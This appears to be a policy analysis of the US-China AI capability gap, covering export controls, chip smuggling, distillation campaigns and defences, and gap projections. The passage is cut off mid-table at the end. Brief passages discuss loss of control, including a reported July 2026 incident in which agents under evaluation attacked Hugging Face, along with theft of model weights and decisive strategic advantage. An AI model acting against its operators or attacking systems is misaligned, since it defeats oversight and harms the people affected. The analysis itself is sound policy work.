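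*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, concludes that chips have probably been smuggled on a scale that significantly undermines the controls. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* put the value of banned chips that entered China over a few months of 2025 at $1 billion. At roughly $40,000 for a leading Nvidia chip, that would be 25,000 chips. This is about half a percent of the 4.5 million chips Nvidia sold in 2025, but it would be enough for a large training run.

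Renting is the largest channel through which Chinese companies get access to advanced chips. Tencent has a deal to rent chips from the American company Oracle, and ByteDance runs a cluster of Nvidia's best chips in Norway, but most of the rented compute is in Malaysia and Singapore. Chinese imports of servers from those two countries fell by about 80% after Malaysia began to require export permits. Chinese companies didn't necessarily lose 80% of the compute, because they may still be able to rent servers there that they can't import.

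The American government has since restricted renting as well. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware cited a Reuters report that Z.ai had delayed its releases because it had less access to advanced chips. Bloomberg reported that data centres in the region had spare capacity at the same time, so the rules probably kept Chinese customers from using the idle chips. On 16 November the United States announced further limits on sales.

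### How much time the controls buy

Export controls affect a country's whole AI industry more than they affect any one model. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) uses this to explain how Chinese companies could still produce competitive models. A determined company can collect enough chips for one training run, but it also needs chips to run experiments and serve millions of users. The shortage showed in July 2025, when Moonshot AI apologised for the slowness of Kimi K2 a few days after its launch. DeepSeek reportedly delayed a model to avoid the same problem.

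The controls also raise the price of compute for Chinese companies, by about 60% according to a tentative estimate in AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*. At 13-fold annual growth, that increase alone delays a laboratory by only about two months. The full effect of the controls must be larger, because many companies can't buy as many chips as they want at any price.

Estimates of what would happen without the controls give a better idea of their value. IFP calculated in December 2025 that the United States would have a 21- to 49-fold advantage in the compute produced in 2026 if no AI chips reached China. Unrestricted sales of the H200 would cut the advantage to between 1.2- and 6.7-fold. If these ratios lasted several years, the formula would give a gap of 14 to 18 months with no chips reaching China and one to nine months with unrestricted H200 sales. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*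 similarly estimates that three million H200s would give China more compute than it could make for itself until at least 2028. Both calculations assume that China would buy the chips, which Beijing's reaction in January makes less certain.

Opponents argue that the controls harm American companies and push China to build its own chip industry. ITIF's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (2025) accepts a ban on sales to the Chinese military but argues that shutting American companies out of the whole Chinese market does more harm than the problem it is meant to solve. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants to sell China more chips so that its developers keep using American technology, which would also benefit Nvidia's business.

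Some evidence suggests that China is becoming less dependent on foreign chips. Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its main AI chip in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Its total output in 2025 was about 800,000 chips. DeepSeek is moving its software to Huawei's chips. Kyle Chan, who testified to the House committee on competition with China, says China is aggressively pursuing self-sufficiency in semiconductors.

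Export controls can speed up China's chip industry and still protect the American lead for several years. Huawei's output is growing from a very low base, and much of it has relied on foreign parts. Beijing's advice against buying the H200 also suggests that China would support its own chipmakers even if the United States dropped the restrictions. The controls may strengthen a future competitor, but that risk matters more for the 2030s than for the next two years.

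Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) makes a different objection, that the controls will largely fail even with good enforcement because AI progress no longer depends so much on hardware. If copying lets a follower do the same work with a quarter of the chips, as IFP's estimate implies, this objection is partly right, because chip controls would lose half their effect.

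The formula can also be used to assess Anthropic's forecast of a 12-to-24-month lead. At 13-fold annual growth, a 12-month lead requires a ratio of 13, which the leading laboratories already have. A 24-month lead requires a ratio of 169, more than three times the present ratio in production. According to Fortune (2025), Gregory Allen of CSIS wrote that year that a lead of more than a year or two was unrealistic even with extremely aggressive controls. The lower half of Anthropic's range looks much more plausible than the upper half.

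### What distillation is worth

Distillation lets a follower skip much of the specialised training that now takes up so much of American laboratories' compute. A large part of that training is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and learns from the attempts that succeed. With distillation, the follower can train on finished solutions and doesn't have to run all the failed attempts. *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, an Economist article published by the Hindustan Times, compares distillation to learning with a tutor.

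DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful model, R1, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. The benefit depends on the size of the model being trained. On a test of graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5%, a model with 32 billion parameters trained on R1's outputs scored 62.1%, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained the same way scored 33.8%.

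The compute saved by distillation also depends on how broad a set of skills the follower wants. For models distilled from R1, Epoch AI found that distillation cut the compute needed for a given score several-fold on the science test, but by a factor of hundreds or more on one mathematics test. Across a wider range of skills, Epoch AI tentatively concludes that a laboratory can save several-fold, but probably not tenfold. At 13-fold annual growth, a three- to fivefold saving equals about five to seven and a half months, a range that includes IFP's figure of 6.5 months.

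The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because both estimates rely heavily on the same R1 experiments. Epoch AI's other evidence is indirect. The open model Olmo 3 beat comparable models while using a sixth as much training data, but distillation was only part of its developers' method. OpenAI's smaller "mini" models perform almost as well as the large ones they imitate. In head-to-head votes, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only 56% of the time. However, mini models often do worse on questions that require a lot of knowledge.

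Saif Khan, a former White House official who worked on semiconductor policy, gives a somewhat lower estimate. He thinks the gap, starting at three to six months, could almost double without distillation. Distillation would then be narrowing the gap by at most six months, and perhaps by only three. Khan has also been a fellow at IFP, so his estimate may not be independent of IFP's.

Some researchers expect less from distillation. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* notes that a stronger model's outputs don't always improve the student model and can interact unpredictably with what it has already learned. Distillation also can't entirely replace reinforcement learning. A lab that wants a model to work well as an agent still has to build practice environments and let the model learn from its own mistakes.

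### The alleged campaigns, the replies and the new defences

In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed roughly 13 million of those exchanges to MiniMax. In September, Anthropic reported that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages in five months, and that Alibaba had collected most of them. Toner's Senate testimony (2026) cites similar disclosures from OpenAI and Google.

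These totals don't measure how much the companies learned from what they collected. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. That would be 25 times the roughly four billion that are enough to distil R1. Yet Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes the effect of the February campaigns as very mixed. It says most distillation is fairly ordinary work, in which a laboratory uses a model to clean and improve data it already has.

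When American officials raised distillation in Chengdu in July 2026, Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique, unlike the laboratories that deny depending on it. This account comes from an American official cited in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The Chinese side was open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments.

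Using American models to produce training data is almost certainly common in China. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other records, and found companies and universities doing this. But many of these projects aimed to build small, cheap models for industry, so they are weak evidence about the best Chinese models.

ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. The reported reasons, according to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, are fear of the White House and a belief that copying Claude can help a company catch up with it but not overtake it. Such a ban is also easier for large companies. Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* argues that independent laboratories distil because they lack data, while the technology giants have their own. Anthropic later accused Alibaba,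 one of those giants, of distilling, which weakens this argument.

American laboratories have started to defend themselves jointly against distillation. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share information about it through an industry body they founded for safety research. Anthropic and OpenAI also hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect suspicious requests. Anthropic says its new measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99% and may cost it 5–7% of its revenue. OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%.

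A 90% cut in data can reduce the benefit by much less than 90%. If MiniMax had collected 10 billion tokens instead of 100 billion, it would still have had more than the four billion needed to distil R1. With a 99% cut, it would have had only one billion. The result therefore depends heavily on where in Anthropic's range the true figure lies, and Anthropic can count only the collection it detects. Anthropic expects others to find ways round the defences, though DeepSeek is reportedly already struggling with them.

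### Ideas, people, data and stolen weights

A follower can also save effort in ways that IFP's estimate of 6.5 months doesn't include. The easiest is to read what others publish. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release with limited public information.

Epoch AI doubts that copying makes up for a tenfold shortage of compute. A laboratory that understood a new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months for a training run, while the leader moved on. MiniMax and Z.ai also use much more compute for experiments than for final training, which they would have little reason to do if they could copy everything that mattered.

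Ideas also travel in both directions. Because most leading Chinese models have open weights, American laboratories can examine them in detail and adopt whatever works. Open weights also help Chinese companies, because foreign hosting services with plenty of Nvidia chips can run the models for customers the developers don't have enough chips to serve.

People also carry knowledge between companies, but higher pay favours American companies. Even early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek after adjusting for prices, according to Epoch AI.

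A laboratory could save a lot by buying training data late. ChinaTalk gives the example of two identical laboratories, one of which waits and pays a tenth of the price for the same datasets and practice environments. The laboratory that waits can spend the savings on chips. For reasons like this, ChinaTalk argues that fast following as a whole is worth more than 6.5 months.

The effect of theft is harder to measure in months. CNAS (2026) lists industrial espionage, distillation and access to chips as three ways China can close the gap. A thief who copied a model's weights would have that model at once, possibly before its public release, but would still need chips to run it and would not automatically know how to build the next one. Theft could therefore give a second country a dangerous capability sooner without changing the usual gap very much, and an average of past gaps would not help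 predict this.

### Whether Chinese laboratories are more efficient

The gap may instead be small because Chinese laboratories do more with each chip. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about 4 × 10^24 arithmetic operations, and guesses that OpenAI used ten times as many for o1. The guess is speculative, but it suggests that the computation needed to match a new capability can fall very fast.

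Part of that fall has nothing to do with the follower's skill. For example, a laboratory might have a sixteenth of the leader's compute and be seven months behind. If compute grows fivefold a year, the leader has 2.6 times as much compute today as it had seven months ago. The follower therefore has to match the older model with about a sixth of the compute the leader had then. If better methods triple the output of each chip every year, seven months of progress accounts for a factor of 1.9, which leaves a factor of about 3.3 to explain.

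Chinese labs may be closing some of the gap through efficiency. DeepSeek's methods for reducing memory use and for reinforcement learning are important inventions, and Allen describes some of its work as genuinely new. The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* reports that Moonshot AI, a company of roughly 300 people, built its own training software because it had too few chips. Dylan Patel, who founded the research firm SemiAnalysis, says Moonshot's small, talented team made up for much of the shortage. Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, wrote that Kimi K3's results "seem impossible to explain through distillation alone".

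The White House, by contrast, said Moonshot AI used banned American chips in Thailand and data taken from American laboratories to train Kimi K3, according to CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. Both explanations could be partly true, since a company can have excellent engineers and also use chips and data it should not have.

Epoch AI gives several reasons to doubt that laboratories with little compute discover efficient methods faster. Testing whether a method works at large scale takes a lot of compute, and most laboratories' compute already goes to experiments. Some methods also save more compute as models grow, which favours the richest laboratories. Google and OpenAI, which have far more compute than most, developed the modern language model and the reasoning model. When a Chinese laboratory publishes a better method, its American rivals can use it too, so it makes everyone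 more efficient without closing the gap.

Efficient training also doesn't guarantee that a model will be cheap to use. Kimi K3 cost an average of $0.94 per task on the Artificial Analysis tests, compared with $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $1.80 for Claude Opus 4.8. That makes it only about 10% cheaper than GPT-5.6 Sol, which is more capable.

The timing of releases doesn't settle whether Chinese progress depends on copying American models. The America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, argues in *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* that Chinese models trail by a steady few months because their makers distil each new American model. But a constant ratio of American to Chinese compute would also produce a constant gap. The stronger evidence for dependence is that Chinese laboratories tend to reach new capabilities in the same order as American ones, a few months later. If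 China had much better methods of its own, it would sometimes reach a major capability first.

Chinese laboratories are clearly good at saving compute, and talent probably explains some of the missing factor of 3.3. But there is little evidence that their efficiency advantage is large or that they can keep it to themselves. Most of the factor seems more likely to come from fast following.

### Adding up the gap

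The observed gap is about seven months. Copying through distillation shortens it by 6.5 months, so without copying China would be 13 to 14 months behind. The compute formula separately gives 13 months.

| Part | Central estimate in months | Plausible range | Main source of doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed gap | 7 | 4 to 9 | Choice of tests and unreleased models |
| Gain from distillation | 6.5 | 3 to 7.5 | Few experiments, mostly with one model |
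| Gap from compute alone | 13 | 7 to 21 | Which chips to count and how fast effective compute grows |

The observed gap is the most certain of the three because Epoch AI measured its seven-month average directly. The recent gap may be shorter. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* notes that DeepSeek put its own V4 model three to six months behind the frontier. Adding two months for unreleased American models, as ChinaTalk does, would raise the observed gap to nine months and the gap without distillation to more than 15.

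The close match between 13 and 13.5 months is weak confirmation, because a different but reasonable ratio or growth rate would have moved the compute estimate by several months in either direction. At the low end of its range, the estimate is barely larger than the observed gap, so China gains little from following. At the high end, distillation alone can't explain why China is so close, and other kinds of fast following or better Chinese methods must matter a great deal.

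The new defences against distillation offer a more direct test of how much it helps Chinese developers. If distillation narrows the gap by six months, Chinese models released well after the autumn of 2026 should fall noticeably further behind. But the United States tightened the rules on rented chips at about the same time, so a wider gap in 2027 could come from either change. The delays at Z.ai suggest that the chip shortage is already having an effect.

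## Projecting the gap over the next few years

The simplest projection of the gap extends each country's trend as a straight line. If the follower is G points behind on the ECI and gains f points a year while the leader gains l, it draws level after

G / (f − l) years

and never does so if f is no larger than l.

A gap of 7 points is a reasonable starting value. China's best model was 9 points behind the American record the day before Kimi K3 came out and 5 points behind the day after. Seven points also equals six months of progress at the leader's recent pace of 14 points a year.

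| Follower's yearly gain | Time until it draws level | Position after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 12 points | Never | 11 points behind |
| 14 points | Never | 7 points behind |
| 16 points | 3.5 years | 3 points behind |
| 18 points | 1.75 years | 1 point ahead |
| 20 points | 1.2 years | 5 points ahead |

An error of 2 points in the follower's yearly gain can change the projection from never catching up to catching up in 3.5 years, or it can halve the wait. An error of 2 points in the starting gap matters less. For a follower gaining 16 points a year, it would change the wait from 3.5 years to 2.5 or 4.5.

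### What the measured rates allow

The rate of Chinese progress fits almost any row of this table, depending on the starting month. In Epoch AI's data, China's record rose by 12 points a year between DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and Kimi K3 in July 2026. The rate is 16 points a year if measured from Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, and 20 if measured from Kimi K2.5 in January 2026. If we use the ends of the scores' 90% intervals, the rate could be from 9 to 15 points a year since DeepSeek-R1, and from 11 to 28 since Kimi K2.5. These ranges are probably too wide, like the range for Kimi K3's gap.

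The data are therefore consistent with a slowly widening gap, a constant one, or a Chinese lead in 2027. A roughly constant gap is the best central projection for the next year. The rate of 20 points covers less than six months and probably overstates the trend, because it ends with an unusually strong model. The rate of 12 probably understates the trend, because it starts with an unusually strong model. The American record also rose faster than usual in the first half of 2026, so the gap shrank by less than 2 points between the releases of Kimi K2.5 and Kimi K3.

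Epoch AI's trend line for the frontier reaches 170 points on 1 January 2027, with a 90% range of 166 to 176 for a new record model. If China improves on Kimi K3 by 12 to 20 points a year, it would reach 163 to 167 by then, three to six months behind the trend line. The recent limits on rented chips and distillation make the longer lag more likely.

Straight-line projections fail when developers find a new way to make progress. Epoch AI's line through models without reasoning would have put the record at about 144 in July 2026, but the record was 162. Straight-line projections also don't account for where the follower's gains come from. A follower that closes the gap by copying should slow down as it gets close, because there is less left to copy. To overtake the leader, China would need faster progress of its own.

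### A gap in months and a gap in capability

Automated AI research could speed up the leader's progress. Suppose both countries gain 14 points a year and the follower is six months, or 7 points, behind. The leader's models then become good enough to triple the pace of its research, so it gains 42 points a year. The follower continues at 14 until its own models reach the same level six months later. By then it is 21 points behind.

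If the follower's pace now triples as well, the gap stays at 21 points. In time, the gap is still six months, because the follower goes through the same stages as the leader on the same schedule. An analyst who tracked only the gap in months would see no change, although the gap in capability had tripled. On the ECI, 21 points is about the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026.

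A head start alone doesn't lengthen the gap in months. The gap lengthens only if AI speeds up the leader's research more than it speeds up the follower's at the same level of capability. This could easily happen, since AI systems doing research need chips to run on and China has far fewer. Suppose the follower's pace only doubles, to 28 points a year.

| Stage | Leader's yearly gain | Follower's yearly gain | Gap in points | Gap in months |
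|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 14 | 14 | 7 | 6 |
| Six months after the leader automates | 42 | 14 | 21 | 6 |
| One year later, with equal help from AI | 42 | 42 | 21 | 6 |
| One year later, with weaker help for the follower | 42 | 28 | 35 | 10 |

Anthropic expects something like the last row. It argues that the advantage of more compute for experiments will grow as AI models do more of the research. The leader could also keep the models that do this research best for internal use, so the follower couldn't copy their outputs.

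### What would keep the gap from growing

Faster copying could offset the leader's acceleration. If the frontier moves three times as fast, a follower has to match each advance within two months instead of six to stay 7 points behind. That would be difficult, because a training run alone takes perhaps three months, but stealing a finished model would be much quicker. According to IFP, AI companies can't currently stop a capable state from stealing their models' weights. If the stolen model could do AI research, the thief could use it to build the next one, given enough chips.

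Diminishing returns would shrink the gap in capability. If research becomes harder and the leader's pace halves to 7 points a year, the follower keeps gaining 14 points a year until it meets the same difficulties. The gap then falls to 3.5 points, but the follower is still six months behind.

The acceleration could also be brief. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) expect growth spurts, because AI will probably speed up some parts of research much more than others. If software already uses 50% of a chip's potential, for example, AI research can at most double its speed on that chip. Further progress then depends on the parts of research that AI can't yet improve. AI might also get much better at optimising algorithms, where success is easy to check, without improving as much at work where success is harder to judge.

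A shortage of compute for experiments limits the leader too. In a model by the AI Futures Project, AI increases the research workforce a thousandfold, and each AI worker is as productive as the best human researchers, but progress speeds up only 25-fold because the workers share the same chips. According to an article in Epoch AI's newsletter, some of the most important methods also work best at large scale. In one set of experiments, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 compared with an older design in small training runs, and by a factor of 26 in runs 30 times as large. Such methods are hard to discover or use without more training compute.

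This shortage would keep the capability gap from exploding, but it wouldn't necessarily help China catch up. If experiments limit progress, the country with more chips can still run more of them.

### From a small lead to lasting dominance

Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that even a short lead could become permanent if the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, is even shorter. If the leading project is six months ahead of the next and the takeoff lasts a few weeks, the leader finishes before the follower begins. It may then have a decisive strategic advantage, which Bostrom defines as enough of a lead, in technology and other respects, to dominate the world completely. If the takeoff lasts ten years, several projects would go through it at nearly the same time, and none would be far enough ahead to dominate.

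The argument holds only if the takeoff is much shorter than the gap and the leader can turn its capability into power before others respond. Chip shortages could slow the takeoff, and theft could end the lead partway through. To dominate other countries, even a very capable AI would need factories, weapons or access to those countries' systems.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines a peaceful route to the same result. Under ordinary growth, a country with twice the output of another keeps that ratio if both grow at the same rate. But advanced AI and robots would let a country turn its output directly into more labour, so larger economies might also grow faster. In the essay's simplest model, output at time t is

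Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is the starting output and k is a constant. The growth rate is always k times the current output, so doubling the output doubles the growth rate. Take two countries that start with growth of 10% and 5% a year, the first with twice the output of the second. After five years the first has three times the output of the second, and after nine years 11 times. In the tenth year the formula gives infinite output, so it can describe only a limited period.

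Forethought considers four objections:

1. **Trade.** Countries that trade grow as one economy. The United States has about a quarter of world output, so the other countries could outgrow it together. A country would need more than half. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Forethought estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%.
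2. **Dependence on others.** No country can make advanced chips alone. Cutting off trade would be very costly at first, but a country whose economy doubled every year could soon recover.
3. **Copying.** Followers can adopt technologies without having to invent them. American AI would also be most profitable when combined with workers and factories abroad, so much of the new machinery would be built in other countries.
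4. **Precedent.** If 51 of 100 equal partners outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Partners who foresaw this might refuse to start, though a shared ideology or binding commitments could reassure them.

Forethought finds the third objection the most convincing. It tentatively concludes that a leading country could outgrow the rest only with a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. American companies would have strong reasons to resist, since they would lose foreign sales. Forethought also notes that most economists don't expect advanced AI to speed up growth much.

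A comment on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* disputes the point about copying. The commenter argues that once AIs do all the research, no humans will know the important secrets, so rivals can't get them through leaks or by hiring researchers away. On this view, a head start of years would be enough even for a small country, and months might be. This could be true of research methods, but it is much less convincing for robots and chips, which buyers can take apart.

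The case for lasting dominance over the next few years is weak because it depends on very fast growth, effective secrecy and a government willing to give up trade. But if AI began to improve itself within weeks, a six-month lead would matter far more than it does now.

### The case in *Why America Wins*

The AI Futures Project expects a small but lasting American lead. In its scenario, China stays three to six months behind through 2028, even though it steals American methods and finished models. *Why America Wins* defends this forecast against readers who thought it underestimated China.

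The argument is mostly about compute. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China had 15%. It assumes that China will pool 10% of the world total in one national project, while the leading American company has 15–20%. That company would then have 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as the Chinese project. With effective compute growing 13-fold a year, the compute formula gives a lead of two to three months, slightly less than the three to six months in the scenario.

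The assumption about a national project favors China, whose companies were still competing with separate models in 2026. If Chinese compute stays divided, the American lead should be longer.

According to the essay, better methods are unlikely to make up for the shortage of chips, because new methods soon leak to every leading company in both countries. The essay also gives little weight to talent. China might eventually have two to four times as many good researchers, which seems small beside a thousandfold increase that speeds up progress only 25-fold. But this comparison understates the effect. If speed rises with a fixed power of the number of researchers, the same figures imply that doubling the number makes progress about 1.4 times as fast, and quadrupling it makes progress about 1.9 times as fast. These figures are probably too high, because the AI workers in the model are also better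 than average researchers. Still, even half that effect would be enough to change which country moves faster.

The forecast also depends on when AI research is automated. The AI Futures Project expects the decisive period to be 2027 and 2028, when China will still lack advanced chips. With poor enforcement of export controls, China could make large numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s, and the American lead could shrink to almost nothing by 2030. Strict enforcement could preserve a strong lead until 2035 or later. *Why America Wins* agrees that China will be in a strong position if automated research takes off only in the 2030s, so its argument is stronger for 2027 than for the long run.

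### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

In May 2026 Anthropic described two possible outcomes for 2028. In the first, the United States has tightened export controls and stopped most distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing, so China does not match the breakthroughs of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. The lead also attracts allies, customers and researchers, who help extend it. In the second, loopholes remain open and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China puts AI to use faster than the United States does, and Chinese companies sell cheap, good-enough AI around the world.

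Anthropic writes that the United States and its allies may be able to "lock in" the longer lead if they act in time. They would have to stop chip smuggling, restrict the use of American chips in foreign data centres, tighten sales of chipmaking equipment and deter distillation. Some of these measures have since begun. Anthropic also wants the US government to promote exports of American AI.

A 24-month lead in June 2028, the upper end of the range, is a demanding assumption. China's best model at that time would have to be no better than Claude Fable 5, which came out in June 2026. Claude Fable 5 scores only 5 points above Kimi K3, and China's record score rose by more than that between April and July 2026. A 12-month lead is plausible. If the American trend continues, it would require China to progress by about 10 points a year, a little below the 12 points a year it has averaged since DeepSeek-R1.

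The compute figures support the same conclusion. Anthropic cites a study that found stricter controls would give the United States about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. In the compute formula, this produces a gap of 11 months, just below Anthropic's range. IFP is more optimistic. It puts the present lead at about eight months and thinks strict controls could raise the compute advantage from 10-fold to well over 100-fold. Together with an end to distillation, this might extend the lead to more than two years in the best case. In the formula, even a 100-fold advantage with no copying gives a lead of only about 22 months.

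Allen doubts that a lead of more than a year or two is realistic, and Ding doubts that a lead in models would quickly change the balance of power. The idea of locking in a lead also fits poorly with Anthropic's own statement that the competition has no finish line. A lead that depends on export controls lasts only as long as they work. There would be a stronger reason to expect the lead to last if American AI had begun to speed up American research.

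### Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company is handing a growing share of AI development to its models and that this is speeding up its work, although no model can yet design its successor alone. The lines of code each engineer adds per day rose roughly eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. In a survey for Claude Mythos Preview, staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive. Technical workers surveyed by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, gave a lower estimate of 1.4 to 2 times.

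IFP describes a more direct test, in which Anthropic gave its models and two human researchers five to seven days to work on an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97% and the humans by 23%. This is impressive, but the test covered only two people and one problem with a measurable result. Lines of code are weaker evidence still, because a company can write eight times as much code without finishing its next model any sooner.

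Anthropic's tests suggest that its Mythos models began a new, steeper trend in capability. Epoch AI had found no such acceleration by August 2026, and in its data Claude Fable 5 was only half a point above the trend line. Anthropic knows its own models better, but Epoch AI compares many companies' models and doesn't sell any of them, so its finding is better evidence about the frontier as a whole.

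Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback is strong enough to be self-sustaining, by which they mean that AI would keep speeding up its own progress even if companies stopped adding staff and chips. This definition is useful because, as METR (2026) notes, people use the term "recursive self-improvement" in very different senses. Fully automated research, for example, need not accelerate if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises quickly enough.

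The condition is that three quantities multiply to more than 1:

return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

The return to research is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research inputs. Efficiency and inputs have each roughly tripled every year, so the return is about 1. The effect of efficiency on capability is about 6.5, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points. The remaining quantity therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra ECI point must make AI research at least 15% more productive.

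Cunningham and colleagues use engineers' reports of how much AI helps them to estimate that the real figure has been about 9% since the launch of coding agents. At that level, the loop would have about three fifths of the required strength. They call the calculation rough and say the figure has been rising.

The threshold is as uncertain as the estimate. The article in Epoch AI's newsletter gives a guess that efficiency grows tenfold a year rather than threefold, with an 80% range from twofold to 50-fold. Tenfold growth would raise the return to research to 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7%, so 9% would already be enough. But according to the same article, much of this efficiency may come from larger training runs rather than research, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI also reported that the share of its research compute used by AI for internal coding grew 100-fold in six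 months. If research inputs are growing that much faster, the return on them is lower. The loop probably can't sustain itself yet, but the evidence doesn't rule out that it can.

The change also might not be visible at once. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the loop with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for infections. When the number is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one in the next generation of models. The number can pass 1 before progress looks any faster, and progress can be fast even when the number is below 1.

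Epoch AI's margins of error give an idea of the delay. A new record model would have to score about 6 points above the trend line to fall outside the 90% range. If the leader's pace rose by half, from 14 to 21 points a year, the leader would take most of a year to get that far above the line. In that time, a follower still gaining 14 points a year would fall about 6 points further behind.

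## How the lead affects when and how risky systems arrive

A longer lead delays when the follower gets risky AI systems but not when the leader does, so the size of the lead matters a great deal for some risks and hardly at all for others.

### Which risk depends on which date

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they can't stop it. This becomes possible once any developer builds a capable enough system, so a longer American lead doesn't postpone the risk. The risk doesn't depend on release either. In July 2026, agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was still evaluating them.

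Conflict between states depends on when the leader gets a risky AI system and when the follower does. Between those dates, only the leader has the weapon. China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned in September 2026 that certain nations and groups can now carry out complex hacking tasks. According to ABC News, he named Claude and GPT as models that make software flaws easier to find and turn into weapons. Once the follower has the weapon too, both sides can attack and retaliate. A longer lead extends the time when only the leader has it, which could deter the follower or frighten it into acting early.

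Widespread misuse depends mainly on when an open-weight model crosses the threshold. Once a developer publishes the weights, it can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

Some misuse comes earlier. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) heard of more AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. Most were familiar kinds of crime. The attackers exploited known weaknesses and gained no abilities that ordinary criminals lacked, but their attacks had become quicker, cheaper and more persistent, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026). The British government believes that AI tools also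 enabled an attack that month on its Department for Work and Pensions. It has not named the tools, so outsiders cannot tell whether an open-weight model was involved.

### The country hidden in a forecast

Most forecasts of AI progress predict when the leading country will reach a given capability, though few of them mention a country. They usually take the best result at each point in time and extend the trend. AISI, for example, found that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it was doubling in less than five months. The best models are American, so a forecast based on this trend is a forecast of American progress.

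Estimates of when risky systems will arrive depend more on the assumed rate of progress than on which of the two countries is considered. Suppose AI becomes dangerous when it can complete tasks eight times as long as today's models can manage, which is three doublings away. The leader would reach that threshold in 24 months if task length doubles every eight months, and in 15 months if it doubles every five. This nine-month difference is larger than the present gap between the two countries.

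The timelines model behind *AI 2027*, a scenario about rapid AI progress, forecasts when the leading AI company will have a system that can replace its best programmers. That company could in principle be in any country, but the scenario makes it American, and the data come mostly from American AI models. AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, is unusual in openly defending the assumption that the leader will be American, mainly by citing the American advantage in compute.

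Compute-based forecasts contain a similar assumption. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy, and when somebody could afford it. She capped spending on one training run at 1% of the output of the largest economy, so her date depends on how much that country could spend. By the compute formula, the date would be about 13 months later for a developer with a sixteenth of the compute, if that developer copied nothing.

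Expert surveys about when advanced AI will arrive don't ask which country will build it. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this within 45 years. Researchers whose first degree was from Asia expected it in 30 years, and those whose first degree was from North America expected it in 74. The gap is weak evidence about the two regions' prospects, because the question covered machines built anywhere and many of the Asian graduates may have been working in American laboratories.

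Later surveys brought the date forward. The 2023 survey, with 2,778 researchers, gave an even chance by 2047, 13 years earlier than the survey of the year before. A half-year gap between the United States and China is negligible compared with disagreements and revisions of this size, and matters only for forecasts that look a few years ahead.

### Whether a new leader would bring the first date forward

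If China overtook the United States, the first risky system would arrive earlier only if Chinese developers reached the threshold sooner than American ones would have. China would have to move faster than the United States to overtake it, but if it overtook shortly before the threshold, the system would arrive only slightly earlier.

Suppose the threshold is 28 ECI points above the American record, American developers gain 14 points a year and China is 7 points behind.

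| China's yearly gain | United States crosses after | China crosses after | Change in first date | Change in second date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 points | 24 months | 30 months | None | None |
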